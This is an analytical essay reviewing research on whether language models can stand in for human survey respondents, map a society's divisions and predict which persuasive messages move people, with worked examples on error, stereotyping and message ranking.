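Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, which is consistent with nearly all of the error coming from the model. Using newer models or adding live news did not reliably help either. The largest improvement, from about 8.0 points to 6.7, came from having the model reason through each person's party, past votes and media habits before answering.

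*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test that combines 20 existing datasets, covering opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model has to predict what percentage of people gave each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an equal split among the answers scores 0. The best of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while ten models scored below zero. If people divided 70 to 30 on a question, an equal split would be wrong by 20 percentage points, and a prediction that closed 40.8 per cent of that gap would still be wrong by about 12.

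Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, and scores rose steadily with model size, so newer models may well do better. But Hu and colleagues found that the training which turns a model into an assistant helps on questions where most people agree and hurts on divisive ones, which political questions often are. Hu and colleagues accept that some of the datasets may have been in the models' training text, though they think asking for a whole distribution of answers largely avoids the problem. Doudkin's results give some reason to doubt this, because asking directly for a distribution worked best when the figures were already public.

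Evidence from outside the United States is thinner, but the pattern is similar. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well but were worse at predicting individuals' answers. On the international questions, their individual predictions were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than simply looking up the most common answer among people with the same demographic details.

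*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the answers of 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey to questions on immigration and ethics, with 30 runs per participant. The simulated national averages were moderately accurate, but the simulated answers varied too little between people. The interviews date from 2022 or earlier, so memorised survey results could have improved accuracy here too. In Ku and colleagues' test of predicting individual answers in Taiwan, accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on partisan attitudes to 23 per cent on sovereignty, a central issue in Taiwanese politics.

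### Who has an interest in the answer

Verasight and Prolific both gain if simulations look bad, because Verasight sells surveys of real people and Prolific supplies human participants to researchers. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that Prolific surveyed 996 Americans and then tried to reproduce their answers. Simulating each person from demographic details produced roughly three times the error of asking the model a single direct question. Adding interview transcripts helped, but no method was as accurate as a second human sample. Doudkin, by contrast, works for a company with a commercial interest in simulated panels, and still concluded that the usual way of validating them proves little. This makes it harder to dismiss the critical findings as the survey industry protecting itself.

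Simulation companies have published much less, and the most detailed result comes from Aaru. In August 2025 the consultancy EY challenged it to recreate a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets without seeing the results. The simulation took a day, compared with six months for the survey's fieldwork. Across 53 questions, the median rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means that the simulation and the survey ranked the answers identically. The simulated results differed from the survey's by an average of 7.1 percentage points per question. Morris and colleagues reported 6.6 for their own simulation, on different questions and a different population. A company that sells simulations and a company that sells surveys found errors of about the same size, but they disagree about whether such errors matter.

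Aaru argues that some of the differences count in its favour. In the survey, 82 per cent of heirs said they would keep their parents' financial adviser. The simulation predicted 43 per cent, and industry studies suggest that only 20 to 30 per cent do. If simulations predicted behaviour better than people's own answers, that would be a serious advantage over polls. But *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article in Nate Silver's newsletter *Silver Bulletin*, notes that nobody predicted in advance what people would do. The industry studies may also have been in the training text, even if the EY survey was not.

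The article also reviews Aaru's forecast for the 2024 presidential election. The day before the vote, Aaru had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. Its overall forecast was more reasonable. Three days before the election, it gave Harris a 50.5 per cent chance of winning, close to the 48.2 per cent in *Silver Bulletin*'s own poll-based forecast.

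Ben Warner, a co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, told the newsletter that academics' failures do not prove that a well-funded commercial system would fail. He has a point, because Verasight tested systems it had built itself. Warner also shared a comparison in which his company's method was more accurate than the one in a recent academic paper. But he doubted that any data would predict a vote better than asking the voter. Companies could answer their critics by following the example of Verasight's researchers and publishing forecasts before elections.

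Outside checks on simulated respondents are only beginning. Simile, which investors value at $2 billion, claims accuracy of 85 to 99 per cent, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026). These percentages mean little unless we know whether they measure matches to individuals, rankings or totals. The polling company Gallup has interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel to build agents with Simile, and is testing the results itself. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* describes the early population estimates as close enough to justify further work, particularly on topics similar to those covered in the interviews, but gives no figures. Gallup will not use simulated responses in its published population estimates.

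### When a rough picture is enough

An average error of 6 or 7 points is often good enough for finding out what worries a country, which side of an argument is ahead, or whether support for a policy is nearer 30 per cent or 70. Interviewing 35 randomly chosen people would give about the same average error on a question that divides the public 60 to 40. Finding 35 people at random is harder than it sounds, whereas a model can answer within seconds.

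Ranking answers by popularity is easier than estimating the share of people who give each one. In Prolific's study, the method that was worst at reproducing the spread of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular one. Such a method might be good enough for a campaign choosing which of ten issues to talk about, but it would be almost useless for finding out whether the campaign has 48 or 52 per cent of the vote.

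It is hard to know when to trust a simulated result. The average error was 6.6 points, but errors on individual questions ranged from 1.8 to 12.8, and the model's answer alone does not show how large the error is. Even the gist can be wrong, as it was on zoning. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Simulations are safest on questions that pollsters ask often and that divide people along party lines, but real polls are already available for those. They would be most useful for new issues or countries with few polls, where the model has less relevant training data and researchers have less evidence to check it against.

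A modest number of human interviews can remove much of this uncertainty. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used surveys on nutrition, politics and economics, and found biases of 24 to 86 per cent with simulation alone and below 5 per cent when real answers were used to correct it. But the simulation added little to those answers, raising the effective sample size by at most 14 per cent, which would make 1,000 interviews worth 1,140.

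## Can models find the lines along which a society divides?

A society's fault lines depend on who agrees with whom, which totals cannot show. Suppose a town's 1,000 voters split evenly on both its wind farm and its car-free high street. In each cell of this table, the first number is for a town where the two views are unrelated, and the second is for a town where they are fully aligned.

| | Backs the car-free street | Opposes it |
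|---|---|---|
| Backs the wind farm | 250 or 500 | 250 or 0 |
| Opposes the wind farm | 250 or 0 | 250 or 500 |

If *x* voters back both plans, the correlation between the two views is (*x* − 250) ÷ 250. It is 0 in the first town, 1 in the second and 0.6 in a town where 400 people back both. If everyone who backs one plan opposes the other, the correlation is −1, and the town is again split into two camps, though along a different line.

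### Finding fault lines in human answers

The simplest method is to compare groups. If 70 per cent of under-35s support the wind farm and 40 per cent of over-65s do, the gap between the two age groups is 30 points. This method finds only the divisions the researcher thought to look for. If the real split were between families who came before the local factory closed and those who came after, a comparison by age might barely show it. Small groups also make the gaps unreliable. With 50 people in each of two groups, the typical error in the gap is about 10 points.

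A second method derives the groups from the answers. Latent class analysis assumes that a population is a mixture of a few types of people, each with its own probability of answering yes to each question. Software then searches for the types that would make the actual answers most likely. In the fully aligned town, it would find one type that backs both plans and one that rejects both, regardless of age or income. But the researcher has to choose the number of types, and software set to find two will return two even where opinion shades gradually from one side to the other.

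Belief networks map opinions rather than groups of people. Each opinion is a point, and the researcher draws a line between two opinions if people who hold one tend to hold the other, after controlling for their other answers. Densely linked opinions form a package, and a dispute might spread from one package to another through an opinion linked to both. It also might not, because the lines show which opinions people tend to hold together (static constraint), not whether changing one opinion would change another (dynamic constraint).

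Researchers can also use language models to draw such maps. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers can train the model further on records of who endorsed what, for example on a debating website, until statements with the same supporters lie close together even if they concern different subjects. The map can hold thousands of beliefs, far more than any questionnaire, and researchers can add a new statement from its wording alone. But people who argue on websites are not typical of the public, and a statement about a new issue may be put in the wrong place because it is worded like statements about an old one.

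All four methods need answers from real people. A simulated population could replace those people only if its members differed from one another in the way real people do.

### Stereotyped groups

In an early test of this, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) wrote a persona for each of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, with details such as age, race, income, party and ideology. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 30 times for each persona. It rated 16 parties and social groups from 0 (cold feelings) to 100 (warm feelings), as the real participants had done.

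The model's national averages looked accurate, and it put the groups in roughly the right order from coldest to warmest. But errors appeared when the researchers split the sample by party and race. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The errors were between 10 and 20 points on the 100-point scale. The simulation therefore made the United States look more hostile than it was.

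Bisbee and colleagues then ran the same regressions on both sets of answers. A regression estimates how strongly each characteristic, such as age or income, is associated with a rating when the other characteristics are equal. In 48 per cent of cases the simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one, and in 32 per cent of those it had the opposite sign. So in about 15 per cent of all cases, a researcher relying on the simulated answers would have got the direction of a difference wrong, for instance by concluding that richer people felt warmer towards a group when they felt colder. The simulated estimates matched the human ones best for ideology.

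The simulated people were also too much alike. Researchers using the simulation to plan a survey on whether partisan hostility had grown since 2012 would have concluded that 33 partisans were enough. Based on the human data, they would have needed nearly ten times as many. The same prompt also gave different answers in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

Models much newer than GPT-3.5 still exaggerate party differences. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey on a wide range of policy issues. Larger models generally did better, but on every issue the models relied heavily on a person's party and used the rest of the profile much less accurately. This works for people who hold their party's usual views, but accuracy fell substantially for rarer combinations such as Black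 Republicans. That weakness matters because enthusiasts for simulated respondents often recommend them for people whom pollsters find hard to reach.

Shor and colleagues also shuffled the facts in each profile without changing their wording. This alone could move the estimate for the whole public by ten points or more. Many of the divisions a researcher would look for are no larger than that, so a division that appears under only one ordering of the facts may not exist.

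In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) simulated 685 participants from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, using 42 questions on subjects from trust and immigration to religion and health. Adding the country's name to a persona made the simulated national averages much more accurate, but adding personal details such as education, income or political position did not consistently improve them further. Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the real individuals' answers, even though the pooled results were enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.02.

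A model would respond to the label in the same way whether it had learned what Hungarians think or what people say about them. Wang points to research on national character in which people agreed about what a nation is like but were wrong about its average personality. Text written by such people could teach a model a nation's reputation instead of what its people are like. A simpler method, averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, came closer to a country's true levels than any version of the model did, and ranked the countries about as well.

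Some of the failures occurred because the prompt gave a range of numbers without saying what each end meant, so the models ranked countries backwards on certain questions. Labelling both ends in words stopped this. Wang used two small open models from 2024, so a larger one might read the scales correctly and make better use of a profile. The finding about neighbouring countries would still be a useful test for it.

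The Pew Research Center's test used richer profiles. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls of the American public. The twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew, like Verasight, depends on interviewing people and so has a stake in the result, but academics without that stake had already found much the same.

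The earlier evidence fits both groups that Pew singles out. When Bisbee and colleagues asked for the opinions of an average citizen, the answers resembled those of Democrats more than those of Republicans, so Republicans may be harder for a model to imitate. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, and a model that relies on this will miss the many who disagree with the party on some issue. Futurism reported that in a 2025 test by Verasight, a small OpenAI model overstated Black respondents' disapproval of President Trump by 15 points. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at the Pew Research Center, warned in May 2026 that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

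Some of the reported error for small groups comes from the human surveys. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that in the firm's first test, simulated estimates for the whole public on familiar political questions came within four points of the survey results, while the average error for subgroups was 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. A poll with only 20 members of a group has a typical error of about 11 points for that group. Even a perfect simulation would seem inaccurate when compared with such a poll, though chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 30 points.

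### Too far apart or too close together?

Verasight's later results seem to contradict Pew's finding that simulated divisions were too wide. In its test on the 2026 Senate elections, Verasight compared its simulated groups with those in a CNN poll. The simulation got the direction of most demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79 between simulated and real divides, but made them too small. In an earlier test by Morris and colleagues, the model's estimates were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because it pulled every group towards an even split.

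The correlation is compatible with this because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps. If a simulation halved every gap between groups, the simulated gaps would still have a correlation of 1 with the real ones.

Much of the conflict probably comes from what the researchers asked the models to produce. A model asked to answer as a member of a group tends to give the group's most typical answer nearly every time, while one asked to estimate the probability of each answer tends to be too cautious. The table applies both tendencies to support for the wind farm in the town's three age groups. The cautious estimates are halfway between the true figure and 50 per cent.

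| Age group | True support | Typical answer every time | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 35 to 64 | 62% | 100% | 56% |
| 65 and over | 40% | 0% | 45% |
| *Gap between youngest and oldest* | *30 points* | *100 points* | *15 points* |

The model has learned the same facts about the town in both cases. Typical answers more than triple the gap between the youngest and the oldest voters, and they also produce the near-unanimity that Pew observed. But they erase the real 8-point gap between the two younger groups, since most people in both say yes. This method therefore exaggerates a division when the two groups' majorities disagree and hides it when they agree.

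Verasight's own tests support this explanation. *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) generated answers for 1,500 real profiles and exaggerated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. Both of the tests that found groups too close together asked for probabilities. In another Verasight comparison, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, 43 per cent of people rated something "somewhat important", but every simulated respondent did. The firm also changed models and questions between these tests, so they can't isolate the cause on their own. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared role-played answers with direct estimates using the same model and questions.

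The choice of questions also affects which error a study finds. If 95 per cent of Democrats and 5 per cent of Republicans plan to vote for the Democrat, the true gap is 90 points. A model can overstate that by 10 points at most, but it can understate it by up to 90. Compression is therefore much easier to find than exaggeration when the question is about voting, whereas Pew asked about a much wider range of subjects. Collecting both kinds of output from the same digital twins, on the same questions, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

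Until someone runs it, a user should distrust the size of any simulated division and check how the model produced it. The direction is more reliable, at least for elections, but it can also be wrong. In the older study of feelings towards groups, 15 per cent of the signs were reversed.

### Combinations of answers

Group averages are only the first way to find a dividing line. Clusters and belief networks depend on which answers occur together in one person. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) examined these combinations directly in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, with similar answers close together, and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one.

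They then took the distance that 95 per cent of people fall within and divided it by the same figure for one real person's distance from another. They call the result the respondent coverage gap:

*coverage gap = distance from real people to simulated people ÷ distance from real people to other real people*

A score of 1 means the simulated population covers the real one as well as a second sample of people would. Higher scores mean some real people have nobody like them in the simulation. Kumagae and Kaneko used the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies to test six models on many groups of Americans who shared characteristics such as sex and age.

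They also built three artificial populations without a language model. The first draws each answer separately, which keeps the right totals but not the links between questions. The second is a latent class model with two types of people. The third, a Gaussian copula, keeps the totals and the correlation between every pair of questions.

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
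|---|---|---|
| Worst of the six language models | 1.275 | 1.370 |
| Best of the six language models | 1.199 | 1.277 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Two types of people | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Totals and pairwise correlations | 1.041 | 1.091 |

Every language model did worse than drawing each answer separately at random in the right proportions. Kumagae and Kaneko acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because they fitted the three artificial populations to the same people on whom they tested them. The models they used were also mostly small or inexpensive. Stronger models, more reasoning and a fuller record of each simulated person's earlier answers sometimes brought the score close to that of the separate draws or better, but no version beat the copula.

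The models had learned something about which answers tend to go together. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the totals for each question, all six models did better than the separate draws. But none did as well as the two-type model, which is built from real answers and describes each group of Americans as no more than two camps.

Some models failed by producing only typical people and leaving out anyone with an unusual mix of views. A researcher looking for clusters in such a population would miss the people between the camps. Other models produced mixes of views far from those of any real participant, so the researcher might find a camp that does not exist.

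Correlations alone can't rule this out. Three issues could each split the town 500 to 500, with a quarter of the voters backing all three plans and the rest divided equally among those who back only the first, only the second and only the third. Any two of the issues would be uncorrelated, yet a voter's views on two of them would determine their view on the third. Comparing correlations can also mislead in practice. On one summary measure, the separately drawn answers, which have no links at all, scored about the same as real people do when researchers compare one half of a sample with the other.

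Building each simulated person from a real one should help, since the real person supplies the combination of traits, but so far it has helped less than one would hope. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that a set of digital twins was about 75 per cent accurate, but that their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they copied, with weaker results on politics. Both figures can be true when most people give the same answer. If 85 per cent of a town says yes to a question, and a model assigns yes to a random 85 per cent of its twins, about 75 per cent of the twins will match their originals, with a correlation of zero. On a question that splits the town evenly, a correlation of 0.2 means placing about 600 of 1,000 voters on the right side, compared with about 500 by tossing a coin.

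### Old divisions and new ones

A language model can easily identify that Democrats and Republicans disagree about guns, or that young people in many countries are less religious than their grandparents, because people have written about these divisions for decades. A manipulator who wants to inflame one of them learns little from a simulation that he could not have read in a newspaper, and the same is true of an election authority trying to predict which rumours will do damage.

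Both would gain more from a division that few people have noticed, but the models are weakest at finding those. The most direct evidence concerns new subjects, on which Morris and colleagues found large errors even for the public as a whole. A quarrel within one town or church leaves little text to learn from, so the model has to rely on what usually divides such people. If a wind farm has split a town between old families and newcomers, a model would probably describe a split between left and right.

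If Baldassarri and Gelman are right that cross-cutting disagreements help to hold a society together, people who cross the usual lines, such as Black Republicans and religious environmentalists, matter out of proportion to their numbers. A simulation that turns them into typical members of their party will make a society look closer to splitting in two than it is. A government might then mistake ordinary disagreement for a crisis, and a manipulator might waste effort on a division that hardly exists.

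A manipulator who guesses wrong has usually only sent a message that nobody shared, but a health agency that addresses Black adults as if they all thought alike may offend the people whose trust it needs.

Defenders have the advantage of being able to ask people openly. Once someone suspects that two opinions divide a population along the same line, a random sample of about 200 people who answer both questions will usually reveal a correlation of 0.2, and about 30 people are enough for one of 0.5. Deciding which pairs of questions to test is harder, because 100 questions make 4,950 pairs. A model can shorten that list at almost no cost, as long as the survey also includes questions the model did not suggest.

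## Can models predict which messages will move people?

A model can describe a society's divisions well and still be wrong about what would widen or close them. Researchers test whether a model can predict the effects of messages by comparing its predictions with the results of earlier experiments on real people.

The most direct evidence appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, committing to a plan before they saw any results, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a finding.

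### Simulating both sides of an experiment

Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, descriptions of hypothetical Americans along with the messages and questions from each experiment, and had it estimate how those people would answer. The predicted effect was the difference in simulated answers between the experiment's conditions, for example between people who had read a message and people who had not. Any error GPT-4 made equally in both conditions would therefore cancel out.

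The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones. The earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different archive of 476 effects, which means the predictions accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the results. Human forecasts were about as accurate once the researchers had pooled them.

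Memorized results can't explain this accuracy, because the correlation remained high (0.90 in the paper's 2024 version) for studies that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 had probably read about many similar experiments, as any human expert making a forecast would have.

The predicted sizes were much less accurate. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, so the 2024 version multiplied every prediction by 0.56. With that correction, a predicted gain of 5 points suggests a real gain of 2.8. Planning an experiment from the uncorrected predictions would mean recruiting far too few people. If the leaflet about turbine noise really lowered support for the wind farm by 2 points, a model with this bias would predict a drop of about 3.6. An experiment designed to detect a 3.6-point drop would have about 3,000 people in each group,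 but it would need more than 9,000 to detect the real one.

One likely cause of the exaggerated effects is that simulated people are too much alike. When nearly everyone in a simulated group gives the same answer, a message that changes that answer changes it for nearly everyone. Park and colleagues' digital twins exaggerated effects even more.

### Choosing among rival messages

A campaign that only wants to find its best message can ignore the exaggeration, because multiplying every prediction by 0.56 doesn't change their ranking. It does need to know how strongly the predictions correlate with the true effects.

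Suppose the wind farm's opponents have 100 candidate leaflets, and the true effects of these leaflets follow a bell curve. Their spread, *s*, is the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the average. The highest of 100 values on a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the leaflet with the best prediction will be about that far ahead of the average prediction. Part of its lead is luck. If *r* is the correlation between predicted and true effects, only a fraction *r* of the lead is real on average, which gives

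*advantage of the best-predicted message over the average one ≈ 2.5 × r × s*

The table uses a spread of 1 percentage point. Its last column assumes that about 60 per cent of voters support the wind farm, and shows how many people would have to read each leaflet for a real experiment to rank them just as well.

| Correlation (*r*) | Advantage over the average leaflet | Extra voters moved in a town of 1,000 | Readers needed per leaflet |
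|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 25 | No number is enough |
| 0.85 | 2.1 points | 21 | About 6,200 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 points | 7 or 8 | About 240 |

Predictions with a correlation of only 0.3 can be useful, because an experiment would need about 24,000 people across all 100 leaflets to match them. But writing more leaflets can't make up for poor predictions, because the best of a larger set is only slightly better. On the same assumptions, a campaign using predictions with a correlation of 0.3 would need about a trillion leaflets to gain 2.1 points.

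The 0.85 correlation from the 2024 archive overstates how well a campaign could predict which of its messages would work best, because the archive's experiments cover different subjects, and people's minds are easier to change on some subjects than on others. Suppose the average effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the effects of messages within each experiment vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Predicting the experiment's average for every message would then give a correlation of 0.85 across the archive, but it would not help a campaign choose among 100 leaflets on one issue, because they would all get the same prediction.

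Megastudies test many messages or interventions side by side on the same outcome, which is closer to a campaign's problem of choosing between messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues compiled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than in the first archive, but the correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This suggests that GPT-4 could rank competing messages or interventions to some extent.

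Its true ability is probably somewhat better than these correlations suggest, because rival messages often have similar effects and chance adds noise to the measured differences. If half of the variation among a megastudy's measured effects were due to chance, even perfect predictions of the true effects would correlate with the measured ones at only 0.71.

A campaign can use models and people together. In a commentary on the *Nature* study, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than relying on either alone. A campaign could also use a model to cut 100 leaflets to ten, then test those ten on voters.

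The ability to predict which messages will move people is just as useful to someone who wants to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley describes the result as showing that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set. Refusing to write propaganda is therefore an incomplete safeguard. But blocking such rankings altogether could hinder health agencies, which might want to use them to decide which rumours to answer first.

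### Differences between groups

Predicting how effects differ between people is harder, and GPT-4's predictions of these differences were weak in the 2024 version. Bickley reports that the model nevertheless performed well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples.

These findings are compatible. Suppose three messages move Democrats by 6, 3 and 1 points and Republicans by 5, 4 and 1. A model that predicts 5.5, 3.5 and 1 for both parties will be accurate within each party, but it won't predict that Democrats respond more than Republicans to the first message and less to the second.

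The higher accuracy for Republicans is surprising because Pew found that digital twins were especially prone to error about Republicans' views. This is another sign that a model can be better at predicting what would change a group's beliefs even when it is worse at describing them.

Part of the weakness may come from the human data. If an experiment's participants divide evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups' effects has twice the random error of the overall effect, so even a perfect prediction of that difference could look poor. Measuring it as precisely as the overall effect would take four times as many people.

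Similar trouble appears in psychology. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. If a message works on young voters but not on old ones, for example, there is an interaction between the message and age.

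How much this matters depends on how often groups actually respond differently to the same message. Zhu and colleagues point to four well-known foreign policy experiments whose effects ran in the same direction across varied countries. If most messages work like this, a model that predicts one effect for everybody loses little accuracy. It would fail on the unusual messages that persuade one group and repel another, which are the ones someone trying to deepen a social division would look for.

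### Newer models

GPT-4 was about three years old when the *Nature* study appeared. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5. Vivalt gave the models economists' registered study plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect directly, without simulating participants. The models could not search the web, and the results came out after their training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

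Vivalt tested GPT-6 Astra on 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, or about 2.6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people 60 to 40. Using the average effect from the other papers as the prediction would have given a median error of 0.082, or about 4 points. On the same 21 papers, Astra's average squared error was 29 per cent lower than that of OpenAI's older GPT-5.1.

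The newer models also exaggerated much less. Vivalt fitted lines relating forecasts to results, where a slope of 1 would mean that the forecasts were the right size on average. The three newest models had slopes between 0.86 and 0.90. GPT-4's scaling factor of 0.56 is a similar measure, but it comes from a different task, simulating survey participants.

Each model also gave a range meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and the ranges did so about that often. Effects with wider ranges were harder to predict, so a wide range was some sign that a forecast should be distrusted. This would be useful, because a few papers with large errors accounted for much of the average error.

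Vivalt's sample mixes many kinds of economic intervention, from cash payments to restrictions on what people can buy, so it has the same limitation as the archive of 70 experiments. Vivalt's results show that newer models are better at judging how large an effect a treatment will have, but not that they are better than GPT-4 at ranking rival messages on one issue.

### Prediction and understanding

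Critics reply that predicting how people will respond is different from understanding why. Bickley warns that a model's plausible explanation for a forecast may come from matching patterns, without insight into what drives people's behaviour. Researchers who trust the explanation may then overestimate what they have learned.

Madden (2025) makes a more technical version of the argument in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, describing what models do as interpolation, or filling gaps between cases in their training data. This can work well for subjects that people have written about at length, but it is not the same as drawing conclusions from a sample of a population.

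As evidence, Madden cites tests in which models, including GPT-4, generated a series of data points and then made further predictions from them. The predictions drifted, although making up more data should not change a coherent forecaster's expectations. The problem persisted after the training that turns models into assistants, and the models with the most such training generally did worse. Simulating each person in a separate conversation avoids this particular failure.

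A campaign can use a leaflet without knowing why it works, but someone who understands why can judge whether the message will still work in another country or after a crisis. A model that interpolates from past cases becomes less reliable as new cases become less familiar. Vivalt's results weaken this concern somewhat, because the models had not seen the findings they predicted, but most new studies resemble older ones. Vivalt suggests that if AI can forecast economists' results this well, economists should perhaps run more ambitious studies.

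Researchers can look for understanding by changing a message and checking whether the model's prediction changes sensibly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), Li and Ji did this with three messages about climate change. They paraphrased each message, then removed its persuasive force, then reversed it. The published results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

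When a message's argument changed, its predicted effects on beliefs and support for climate policy generally changed in the expected direction. For example, reversing a message about the scientific consensus lowered the predicted effect on belief by about 4.5 points. Predicted effects on action did not follow this pattern. Removing the message's persuasive force raised the predicted effect by about 3.5 points, and reversing the message lowered it by only 1.3. The model apparently detected the argument's direction but could not reliably predict how it would change people's behaviour.

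### From survey answers to behaviour

The 70 experiments in the *Nature* study all involved Americans, who mostly read a text and then reported their attitudes or intentions. A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as vote or get vaccinated, and has to reach them while they are busy with other things. Effects under those conditions may be much smaller, and a model that predicts survey answers well may not predict those effects at all.

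Li and Ji's main test covered both attitudes and behaviour. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate interventions or none. Participants reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and could also do a task to get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji gave three small models each participant's profile and the text the participant had seen.

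The language models predicted individual answers about as accurately as two ordinary regressions, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24. But their errors in predicting treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions', at around 9 points compared with about 4, and they were least accurate about the trees. Each intervention had only about 80 participants per country, so part of every method's error must come from chance in the human results. This affects all the methods equally, so it can't explain why the language models did worse.

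The reason seems to be that the simulated people's actions followed too closely from their beliefs. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour. The simulation had too few people who worry about the climate but do nothing about it.

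Anyone who checks a simulation only against ordinary survey answers would overlook this problem. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants can support valid conclusions about real ones. Li and Ji took the natural approach of trying several prompts and keeping the one whose answers looked most human. The chosen prompt made predictions of treatment effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the error for tree planting rose from 8 points to 44.

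Field experiments, which researchers run in everyday settings, measure behaviour more directly. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested an OpenAI model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 such experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, the model had to choose between the true conclusion, its opposite and a statement that the two variables were unrelated. It was right 78 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 33 per cent, and guessing only between the two statements that claimed an effect would probably score about 50, because journals mostly report effects. The test did not cover the size of effects, and many of the papers had been public for years, so the model may have seen their results in training.

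When the researchers repeated each question, the model was right nearly every time on 71 per cent of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18 per cent, so a consistent answer was not necessarily correct. It performed worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Societies often divide over these subjects, and a mistaken forecast about them could do a lot of damage.

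In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) examined two field experiments on COVID vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. In both, official records showed who had received a vaccine. In the Swedish experiment, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. Four open models, after training on related experiments and surveys, predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

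Without any extra training, GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, which matches the published result. But GPT-4o was trained after the study was published, so it may have reproduced the figure from its training data instead of predicting it.

Batistoni and colleagues then trained the open models on a fifth of each experiment's participants. This made the predicted vaccination rates realistic, but the predicted effects mostly copied the effects in that fifth, including chance errors. In Sweden, the models trained only on this sample had an RMSE of 2.3 to 3.0 points, while a forecast of no effect for every treatment had an RMSE of 2.3.

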